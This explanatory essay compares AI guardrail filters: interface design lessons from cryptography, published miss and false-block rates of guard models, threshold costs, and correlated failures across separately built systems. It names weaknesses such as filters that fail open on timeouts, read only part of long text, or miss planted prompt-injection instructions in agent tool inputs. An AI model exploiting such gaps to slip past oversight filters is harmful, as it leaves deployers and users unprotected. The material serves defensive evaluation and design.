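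The freelancers' code also shows how much an interface can influence a single choice. A program should add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. The password function bcrypt adds a salt automatically, so all seven freelancers who used it had random salts. PBKDF2 requires the programmer to supply one, and four of its five users supplied a random salt. Of the 17 who used functions that neither add nor require a salt, only one added a random one. The freelancers chose these functions themselves, so the bcrypt users may also have known more about passwords.

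### Safe defaults, few options and visible failure

Designers had developed rules for such interfaces before these experiments, but most of their advice remains untested. In *Don't forget your classics*, Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues (2021) found 883 recommendations in 65 papers on making programming interfaces easier to use. Fewer than a quarter had empirical support, and the share was even smaller for advice on security interfaces.

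*Usable Crypto APIs*, a design guideline from the German university H-BRS, summarises ten rules for cryptographic interfaces that the cryptographer Matthew Green and the usability researcher Matthew Smith published in 2016. Defaults should be safe and unambiguous, and incorrect use should cause visible errors. Where possible, ordinary functions should include the cryptography, so that most programmers never have to deal with it. An interface should also be powerful enough for the whole job, and PyNaCl was not when developers had to store keys.

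NaCl, the library behind PyNaCl, takes the idea of few options especially far. Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe (2012), in *The security impact of a new cryptographic library*, list nine steps that a programmer typically needs to encrypt and sign a message. NaCl does the equivalent in one:

`c = crypto_box(m, n, pk, sk)`

The programmer supplies the message `m`, a nonce `n`, the recipient's public key `pk` and the sender's secret key `sk`. The result `c` is encrypted and protected against tampering. The programmer does not have to choose an algorithm, because each function has exactly one default combination of primitives, as Bernstein, Janssen and colleagues (2013) explain. But the programmer still has to choose the nonce and can get it wrong. NaCl leaves this choice open because different protocols need different kinds of nonce.

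NaCl's C++ version also makes failures hard to ignore. A failed operation raises an exception, which stops the program unless the programmer has written code to handle it. With cryptlib, an older library, the programmer has to check the result of every call, and a program that skips a check may silently corrupt or leak data. NaCl's C version reports a failure by returning −1, which a careless programmer can ignore.

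Google's library Tink puts a safer interface on top of existing libraries. Google (2018) describes it as "hard(er) to misuse" and says it also guards against many weaknesses that Google's testing project found in the underlying libraries. The same approach could work for guard models, since someone could publish a safer wrapper for Llama Guard without retraining it.

### When a model writes the code

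AI models now write much of the code that calls these libraries. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.5, to write Java programs for 12 security tasks. They collected 23,760 programs and checked the valid ones (those that compiled and used the required library) for 13 known kinds of misuse. When the models had no extra help, 58.5% of Llama's valid programs and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained at least one misuse.

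The models made no detected mistakes in some tasks, such as digital signatures. They did badly on tasks that required several security decisions the instructions didn't mention. Every valid program that Llama wrote to validate a certificate contained a mistake, and Acar's developers also failed completely at this task.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether reference material reduced misuse. A search system picked the five most relevant passages from a collection and added them to the model's instructions. When it searched the whole collection by meaning, misuse fell by about 29 to 33 percentage points for Llama and 22 to 31 for GPT-5.5. The table shows what happened when the system could search only one type of material, and when the researchers simply told the model to write secure code.

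| Help given to the model | Misuse by Llama-3.3-70B | Misuse by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| An instruction to write secure code | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Reference documentation for the library | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Official developer guides | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Secure code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Descriptions of known mistakes | 29.5% | 0% |

Code examples worked well for both models, much as they had for the developers in Acar's study. The descriptions covered the same mistakes that the researchers checked for, so the zero is weak evidence about mistakes nobody has listed. With only 12 tasks, most of the differences between types of material are also uncertain.

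These rates may overstate the problem with current coding agents, because the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off and neither model could test or revise its work. But ordinary tests would miss many of these mistakes, so to catch them an agent would need a security checker or a library that reports misuse. Warnings like those of Gorski and colleagues may suit agents well, because an agent that runs its code can read the warning and try the suggested fix straight away.

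### A checklist for guardrail interfaces

All of these experiments used cryptography, and none asked developers to install a guardrail. The checklist below therefore applies the design rules to guardrails by analogy, and there is no direct evidence that it would reduce mistakes.

| Part of the interface | Possible mistake | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | The deployer keeps a threshold that suits another product | Offer a few named settings with published miss and false-block rates, and a tool that measures both on the deployer's own messages |
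| Timeout | The program treats a message as safe because no verdict arrived | Return "not checked" as a separate result, and block the action unless the deployer has chosen otherwise |
| Prompt format | The deployer sends plain text to a guard model that expects a particular layout | Accept the message, the speaker's role and the policy separately, and build the prompt automatically |
| Languages | The filter gives a low score to a language it can't judge | List the tested languages and return "not supported" for others |
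| Length limit | The filter reads only the start of a long document | Check the whole text in overlapping pieces, or return an error |

The approach used in cryptography is hardest to apply to the threshold. NaCl can choose one good combination of algorithms for nearly everyone, but no single threshold suits every deployer. Without a default, deployers would have to choose a threshold themselves, and many would probably copy a number from an online example, as PyCrypto's users copied DES. Named settings reduce the choice to a few options whose consequences the deployer can see. They also help when the provider updates the model, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different in the new version. The provider can then adjust the number behind each setting to keep its false-block rate about the same.

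Timeouts show why a filter's failures should be visible to the program that uses it. Suppose a filter function returns "true" for a harmful message and "false" for a harmless one. If the service doesn't answer within two seconds, a programmer who wants to keep the chatbot running might have the function return "false". The chatbot then works normally during an outage, but without a filter. An attacker may be able to cause the timeout by sending very long messages. If the function can also return "not checked", the program can block some actions and allow others. A bank's chatbot might refuse to transfer money until the filter recovers but still tell customers the bank's opening hours.

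The interface should make clear that checking a long document in pieces makes the filter more likely to block it wrongly. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will block about 18% of harmless documents that have 20 pieces. The deployer may therefore need a different threshold for documents than for short messages. The pieces should overlap because a harmful request could otherwise be split between two of them.

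Two of Green and Smith's other rules apply to guardrails. One allows a testing mode with reduced security, which for a guardrail could mean recording verdicts without blocking anything. The software should display this mode prominently so that nobody launches a product with it on by accident. The other is to build protection into ordinary functions, which would help with text that deployers forget to filter. For example, a framework that connects a chatbot to web search could send every search result through the filter by default.

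Researchers could test the checklist by randomly assigning developers to different guardrail interfaces and asking them to protect the same chatbot. They could then send each protected version harmful and harmless messages, long documents and text in several languages, and switch off the filter service partway through. Repeating the test with coding agents would be cheaper and would show whether the same designs help both people and models.

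## Tests of shared guardrails against the harms deployers face

A good interface is little use if the guard model behind it can't detect the harm. Most shared guard models were trained to detect a standard list of harms, such as violence and hate speech, but a deployer may worry more about unlicensed financial advice, unauthorised payments or a chatbot promising refunds the company never offered.

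### How a guard model reaches a verdict

The deployer's software gives Llama Guard a message in a template that lists prohibited categories, and the model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a deployer who runs the model can also calculate a score from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and compare it with the threshold. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

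A deployer can edit the list of categories in Llama Guard's template, but Meta trained the model on examples labelled under its own list. Llama Guard 3 uses the MLCommons hazards, while Google's ShieldGemma has a shorter list that includes sexual content, hate speech and harassment. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), which proposes a rival model, Llama Guard adapts poorly to new categories outside toxic language.

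OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that some older classifiers infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, without being given a written policy. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the deployer's policy as input and writes out its reasoning before giving a label. A gaming forum could give it a rule about cheating, and a shopping site could give it one about fake reviews. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the documentation for the larger of its two versions, warns that the model works correctly only with a message layout called harmony.

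The categories a guardrail checks for can greatly affect how much it flags. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of an annotated sample of therapy conversations, compared with 2% for OpenAI's moderation model and 1% for ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which therapists routinely give, so a therapy service would want to turn that category off.

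### Financial rules

Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested four guard models on 10,400 messages that testers had written to provoke failures in financial question-answering systems. Annotators judged 5,898 of the messages unsafe under Bloomberg's own categories. The researchers measured false blocks separately on 649 ordinary business questions. They ran each model with its standard prompt, then with a prompt that added Bloomberg's categories.

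| Guard model | Misses, standard prompt | False blocks, standard prompt | Misses, expanded prompt | False blocks, expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 93% | 0.0% | 98% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 0.2% | 77% | 5.2% |
| Aegis (based on Llama Guard) | 83% | 0.5% | 78% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 0.0% | 65% | 32.8% |

Describing the new categories to the models helped very little, except for ShieldGemma, which caught more unsafe messages but also blocked a third of the ordinary questions. The models usually caught messages about crime, violence and racial discrimination. Almost all let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about an investment fund. None caught a question about how to keep evidence of non-compliance out of a quarterly disclosure.

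The shared models would do somewhat better in a well-built product than they did in this test. About 29% of the unsafe messages were jailbreak attempts, and the researchers didn't use the separate model that Meta supplies for those. They also didn't test an in-house filter, so the results show a gap in the shared models but don't show that a bank could close it on its own.

### Actions that depend on who asked

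AI agents add another difficulty, because the same action can be harmless when the user requests it and harmful when an attacker does. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. Ray then tested it on AgentDojo, a public test in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. There it flagged only 54% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' genuine tasks.

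The 54% is 19 out of 35 instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 70%. The model also received each instruction without the document that contained it. If a planted instruction is to make an ordinary payment, its wording alone doesn't show that it came from an attacker.

Another of Ray's experiments tested whether models use information about where an instruction came from. It used 123 pairs of identical actions. In one version of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised version it came from a tool's output. A small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5 3B, rated the unauthorised version as riskier in only 15 pairs and scored the two equally in the other 108. The larger 7B model rated it as riskier in 116. A deployer who wants to protect an agent therefore needs to tell the filter where each instruction came from, and needs a model that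 can use that information.

Ray also used the 3B model to filter a working agent's tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the filter blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the simulated office work, no attack had succeeded even without the filter, but the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without the filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 only with it. A deployer can't predict such effects from miss and false-block rates on a fixed list of messages, and so has to test the whole agent.

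### Models that read the deployer's policy

A model that takes any policy as input should handle unusual rules better than one with a built-in list. The main evidence for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from its developer, OpenAI, in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them.

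| Model | Accuracy on OpenAI's multi-policy test |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety training | 32.1% |

These scores are less alarming than they look. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only 47% if its errors were independent. The extra training clearly helped, since each safeguard model scored more than 11 percentage points higher than the ordinary model it came from. But the score doesn't distinguish misses from false blocks, so a deployer can't use it to predict how either rate would change.

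OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that they may be worth building for more complex risks. It gives no figures, but the finding is more credible because it is unfavourable to OpenAI's own model. A new product rarely has that many examples. Its deployer could start by giving gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy, have people correct its classifications, and later train a classifier on the corrected examples.

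Reading a policy for every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. For some risks, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content on a relevant topic, then has Safety Reasoner examine only that content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

Independent results for gpt-oss-safeguard are mixed. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three downloadable guard models on 13 public datasets, most of which contain attacks. They work at Microsoft, which sells its own filter but didn't include it in the test. On average across the datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, which has built-in categories, did about as well (46% and 7%). Granite Guardian, a smaller model from IBM, did worse on both measures (59% and 10%).

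Faulkner and colleagues then showed a large general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked it to judge whether each verdict was right. With the best set of examples, reversing the verdicts GPT-5.4 considered wrong would have raised gpt-oss-safeguard's average accuracy from 69% to about 83%, with gains on nine of the 13 datasets. Much of the weakness seems to come from the size or training of the guard models rather than from messages that are impossible to judge. However, running a large model on every message may cost more than a deployer can afford.

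### Failures of real chatbots

Most of these tests use messages that researchers wrote or collected to challenge a filter. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead started from public chatbot failures. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 for which they had enough of the original conversation. They wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaved properly, and ran both sets through ten filters to see which failures the filters would have caught. The researchers work at Giskard AI but tested none of its products.

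The table shows seven of the ten filters and three general-purpose models that the researchers used as filters for comparison. It reports false alarms as a count of conversations because the paper's "false positive rate" divides them by everything the filter flagged, not by the number of safe conversations.

| System | Failures caught, out of 68 | False alarms, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
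| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The filters missed many failures because they weren't designed to detect that kind of harm. More than a third of the incidents involved false information. Meta's BlenderBot, for example, called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A filter that checks for hate or violence can't detect that the statement is false unless it can look up the facts. Other chatbots offered free products without authorisation or insulted the company that ran them. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse, so a filter built mainly to stop attackers would address a small part of the problem.

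The general-purpose models did much better than the filters, but they received RealHarm's own list of ten hazards and could read the whole conversation, while many of the filters judged one message at a time. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the models' greater ability. Still, a deployer can write a suitable list of hazards and supply the full conversation without building a new model.

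The sample is small, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark. It also leaves out failures that filters stopped before anyone could report them, so the results are a better guide to the remaining problems than to how much harm filters prevent overall.

### What developers report about their own filters

Developers can design an in-house filter for one product, but they often publish little about how well it works. Oak National Academy, a public body in England, runs Aila, an assistant that helps teachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* that Aila runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Oak didn't consider that model's built-in protections sufficient for schools. Oak added its own moderation agent, which reads each section of a lesson without seeing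 the teacher's request.

The agent rates the section from 1 to 5 in several categories, where 5 means no concern. A lower score in a "content guidance" category, such as upsetting language, produces a note for the teacher, while a lower score in a "toxic" category, such as encouraging violence, blocks the lesson and ends the session. A general-purpose filter wouldn't normally make this distinction, but a history teacher needs it to plan a lesson on the Holocaust.

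Oak had an unusual advantage because its experts had already labelled its existing lessons for sensitive content, so it could compare the agent's judgements with theirs. It made the agent deliberately oversensitive, accepting that this would block some suitable lessons. Clark and colleagues explain why Oak wanted its own filter, but they don't give a miss rate or a false-block rate, so readers can't tell whether it works better than a shared one.

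They do describe a testing mistake that other deployers could easily make. Oak first ran the agent on completed lessons, and the verdicts often differed from those the agent had given while teachers were using Aila. The agent might judge a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" toxic from its title alone, but acceptable once the text shows that it is about religious ethics. In real use, Aila would have blocked the lesson before writing that text. Oak now tests lessons one piece at a time, as the agent receives them in use.

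Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters around its Claude models, trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026 it reported that their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

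Anthropic was measuring its own product, and only on a narrow group of very dangerous topics. The successor needs little compute partly because it reuses internal states that Claude has already computed, which a bank that rents access to Claude can't do. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that a model's developer can build an efficient filter, but weak evidence about what an ordinary deployer could achieve.

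### Shared and custom filters on the same task

The most useful direct comparison comes from Singapore, where people often mix English with Chinese, Malay and local slang. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) compare a filter they built for the Singapore government with filters from large technology companies. They use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful messages and most of the messages it flags are harmful. The table shows results for Singlish (Singapore's variety of English) and Tamil from a local test, and for one general English test.

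| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported | 76.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 68.2 |

The custom filter scored far higher than the shared filters in Singlish, but lower than two of them in Tamil and one in general English. Tan and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to local training examples. The same design scored an average of 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean websites, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets.

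Local examples also greatly improved a shared model. In an early trial, the team retrained Llama Guard 3 on Singlish text, and it scored 89.8 on the Singlish test, slightly above the 85.8 of the team's own design. Having the right examples therefore mattered more for accuracy than whether the underlying model was shared or custom. The team chose its own design largely because retraining it took about a minute on an ordinary processor, compared with 16 hours on a specialised chip for Llama Guard.

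The custom filter isn't fully independent either. It sends each message to an OpenAI model that turns the text into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier built by the team uses those numbers to classify the message. If OpenAI changes that model, the team may have to retrain and retest its classifier. The filter is also shared within the Singapore government, which offers it to developers of different public services.

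This comparison probably favours LionGuard 2. Its developers ran the test, built the Singlish benchmark and matched the other filters' categories to their own. They also used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so the shared filters might have done better with thresholds adjusted for Singaporean text. But the gap in Singlish is more than 18 points, and the result for the retrained Llama Guard suggests that much of it is real.

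A comparison in healthcare supports the same conclusion but is easier to doubt. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), the health technology company Verily tested its own filter for detecting mental health crises on 1,800 messages from its own dataset. The filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. Verily reports that its filter did significantly better than filters from OpenAI and Nvidia, which were not built specifically for this task. Because Verily created both the filter and the test, both could easily reflect the same view of what counts as a crisis, which would favor its filter.

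### One threshold for two deployers

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the deployer. Suppose a bank runs a research assistant for its own analysts and a chatbot for the public. A wrongly blocked message costs $1 in either product. A harmful message that the filter misses costs $50 in the research assistant, where a colleague will probably notice the problem, and $500 in the public chatbot, where it may lead to a complaint or a fine.

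Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. Letting the message through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. The bank should therefore block the message when

p > F / (F + M)

The research assistant should block a message when its chance of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. For the public chatbot, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. If a message has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chatbot should block it and the research assistant should let it through. A provider that sets one threshold for both will make the wrong decision about that message in one of them.

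The two sets of ShieldGemma results from Gehrmann and colleagues show how much this can matter. Expanding the prompt had the same effect as lowering the threshold. The table applies the rates from both sets to 10,000 messages in each product, 100 of them harmful.

| ShieldGemma's prompt | Misses | False blocks | Cost in research assistant | Cost in public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 | 0 | $4,500 | $45,000 |
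| Expanded | 65 | 3,247 | $6,497 | $35,747 |

The research assistant does better with the standard prompt and the chatbot with the expanded one. Together they cost $40,247 if each uses its better prompt, $42,244 if both use the expanded prompt and $49,500 if both use the standard one. The bank can run both products on the same downloaded model and still choose the prompt for each separately.

The best setting also depends on how rare harmful messages are. In this example, the expanded prompt is worth using only if a miss is more than about 130 times as bad as a false block. If only one message in 10,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be about 13,000 times as bad. Gehrmann and colleagues make a similar point with a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages. If 0.01% of messages are malicious, the filter blocks about 100 harmless ones for each malicious one it catches.

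Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing a filter's misses always makes it less useful in some other way, such as by causing more false blocks or longer delays. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested. They are right about false blocks if a deployer only moves the threshold. Ray states the limit more precisely: for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no combination or adjustment of filters using that information can beat. But new information, such as where an instruction came from, can reduce both kinds of error.

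To choose a threshold, a deployer needs to know how often messages with a given score are harmful in its own traffic. A score of 0.02 isn't necessarily a 2% chance of harm, especially if the developer trained the model on different messages. Deployers usually have people label a sample of real messages, then count the errors at several thresholds. Privacy rules can make this impossible, because some services promise customers that no employee will read their messages. Faulkner and colleagues tried to estimate a filter's errors without human readers by training other models on public data. Those models helped identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but even in the best case their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

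## Experiments on whether different components fail separately

A company that builds its own filter to avoid a monoculture relies on it to miss different cases from other companies' filters. In the earlier example of 100 deployers, in-house filters lost their advantage once the correlation between their misses rose above about 0.33. At that level, about 4% of harmful cases get past both of two in-house filters picked at random, the same share that gets past the more accurate shared filter. Researchers have rarely measured this overlap for safety filters, but they have studied it in ordinary programs and in language models.

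### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the majority answer. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions rarely fail together. The Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed.

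Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Each test required 241 results, and the program failed the test if any of them differed from those of a reference program.

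The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Having the same teachers doesn't explain this, because programs from both universities shared faults. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those too. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Even the student who had worked most on this kind of software made several mistakes that others also made.

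### Why voting still helps

Supporters of N-version programming replied that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had used methods close to those the supporters recommended and had also found that failures were not independent.

They had never concluded that voting was useless. In their own data, a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million. Correlated failures made the benefit much smaller than the theory predicted, but it was still large because voting helps whenever two programs get a case right that the third gets wrong.

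The tenfold excess is also small in absolute terms. Two of the students' programs picked at random both failed about 13 tests in a million, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.02. Some pairs' failures were much more strongly correlated, at about 0.59 for the two programs that shared 323 failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99.

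Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all failures across the 48 programs. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so 130.99 is a smaller improvement than it first appears.

Voting was less effective against a mistake that many agents made. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is much larger than it needs to be to contain them. When two programs in a group of three make this mistake, they outvote the correct one.

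These shared mistakes made many programs fail identically. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems. The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' when used alone, but less reliable in groups of three (131 failures per million tests, compared with about 40 for the students' programs).

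Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested which kinds of variety help most in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Using several programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Two deployers that run the same guard model with differently worded instructions may therefore get less variety than they expect.

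An older review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Separately built components with nothing in common can still fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that one harmful message in ten is hard to recognise. Two filters each miss 64% of the hard messages and 4% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 4.2% of all harmful messages get past both filters, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.36, slightly above the threshold.

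The results of Nogueira and colleagues fit this explanation. Their programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones.

Ordinary testing may not remove these shared failures. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that test writers tend to make the same mistakes as programmers. Similarly, a team that doesn't recognise a certain kind of fraud will probably leave it out of both the filter's training data and the tests.

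### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. One dataset, from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Pairs of these models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second dataset, which covered 71 models from Stanford's HELM project, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

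Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when both their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, so the pattern may depend on the task.

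Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have shut out only about 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But the simulation shows that using a variety of models may do little for people whom most models rate badly.

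The figures of 42% and 60% don't apply to filters. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a filter that misses a harmful message can give only one, "safe". Two filters that miss the same message therefore always agree. For filters, the important figure is how often both miss a message, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out.

### Predicting which models fail together

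A deployer that wants an independent second filter would like to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026) proposes a test that needs no labelled data. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together, correcting for the length of the answers and how often each character appeared. Two texts with similar phrasing and structure take up much less space compressed together than separately.

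Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers measured meaning in two other ways. Still, the majority answer was wrong on 11.4% of questions for groups of five models chosen for their variety, compared with 12.7% for other equally capable groups.

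This could help a deployer choose between general-purpose models before it has collected any harmful messages. It is less useful for comparing finished guard models, because many of them answer in a word or two, which leaves almost nothing to compress.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Kim and colleagues calculated their chance figures as if every wrong answer were equally likely to be chosen, but a good exam question often has one wrong answer that many people choose. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, and the later one reanalyses data from the same two sources. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

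However, this adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. The researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a question that exposes a weakness shared by all the models looks hard. They showed this with 40 random forests, a standard type of statistical model, trained to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They found almost no excess correlation between the forests when they analysed the forests alone, but it became visible when they added other types of model that made different mistakes.

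They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For the HELM models, they couldn't tell whether the errors were independent or whether the models were too similar to show the problem. In the Hugging Face data, they concluded that some monoculture remained, because the models grouped more by developer and model family than by the subjects they were good at.

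The choice of baseline affects how to explain joint failures, but not how many occur. In the earlier example with hard and easy messages, allowing for difficulty reduces the correlation from 0.36 to zero, yet 4.2% of harmful messages would still get past both filters. A regulator worried about many banks failing at once should therefore use the unadjusted correlation. The adjusted one is more useful to a bank deciding whether another filter would help. If the overlap comes from messages that are hard for every filter, a new team's filter will probably miss them too, but if it comes from shared training data, a filter trained on different data may catch the messages the others miss.

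### Different filters, same base model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards stacked around the same model. They found no pair whose failures were measurably more correlated than the results of running the same test twice with no safeguard.

One reason to expect overlap is that most teams build a guard model by taking a general-purpose base model, already trained on a vast amount of text, and training it further on examples of harmful and harmless messages. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) and *TRACE* (2026) identify the base models of several well-known guard models. The seven guard models in the table use base models from only four families.

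| Base model family | Guard models built on it |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | Llama Guard 3, Aegis 2.0 |
| Mistral | WildGuard, MD-Judge |
| Google's Gemma | ShieldGemma |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard |

In-house filters often start from the same families, as JPMorgan's Fence, *MAS-Guard* and *Persona Guardrail* do.

Suppose two banks with different staff, data and rules each build a filter by retraining the same base model on their own customers' messages. If the base model never learned a slang term for money laundering, and neither bank's examples contain it, both filters will probably miss it, even though they look independent. Neither bank can find the shared cause by examining its own work, because the gap is in the base model's training text, which someone else chose years earlier.

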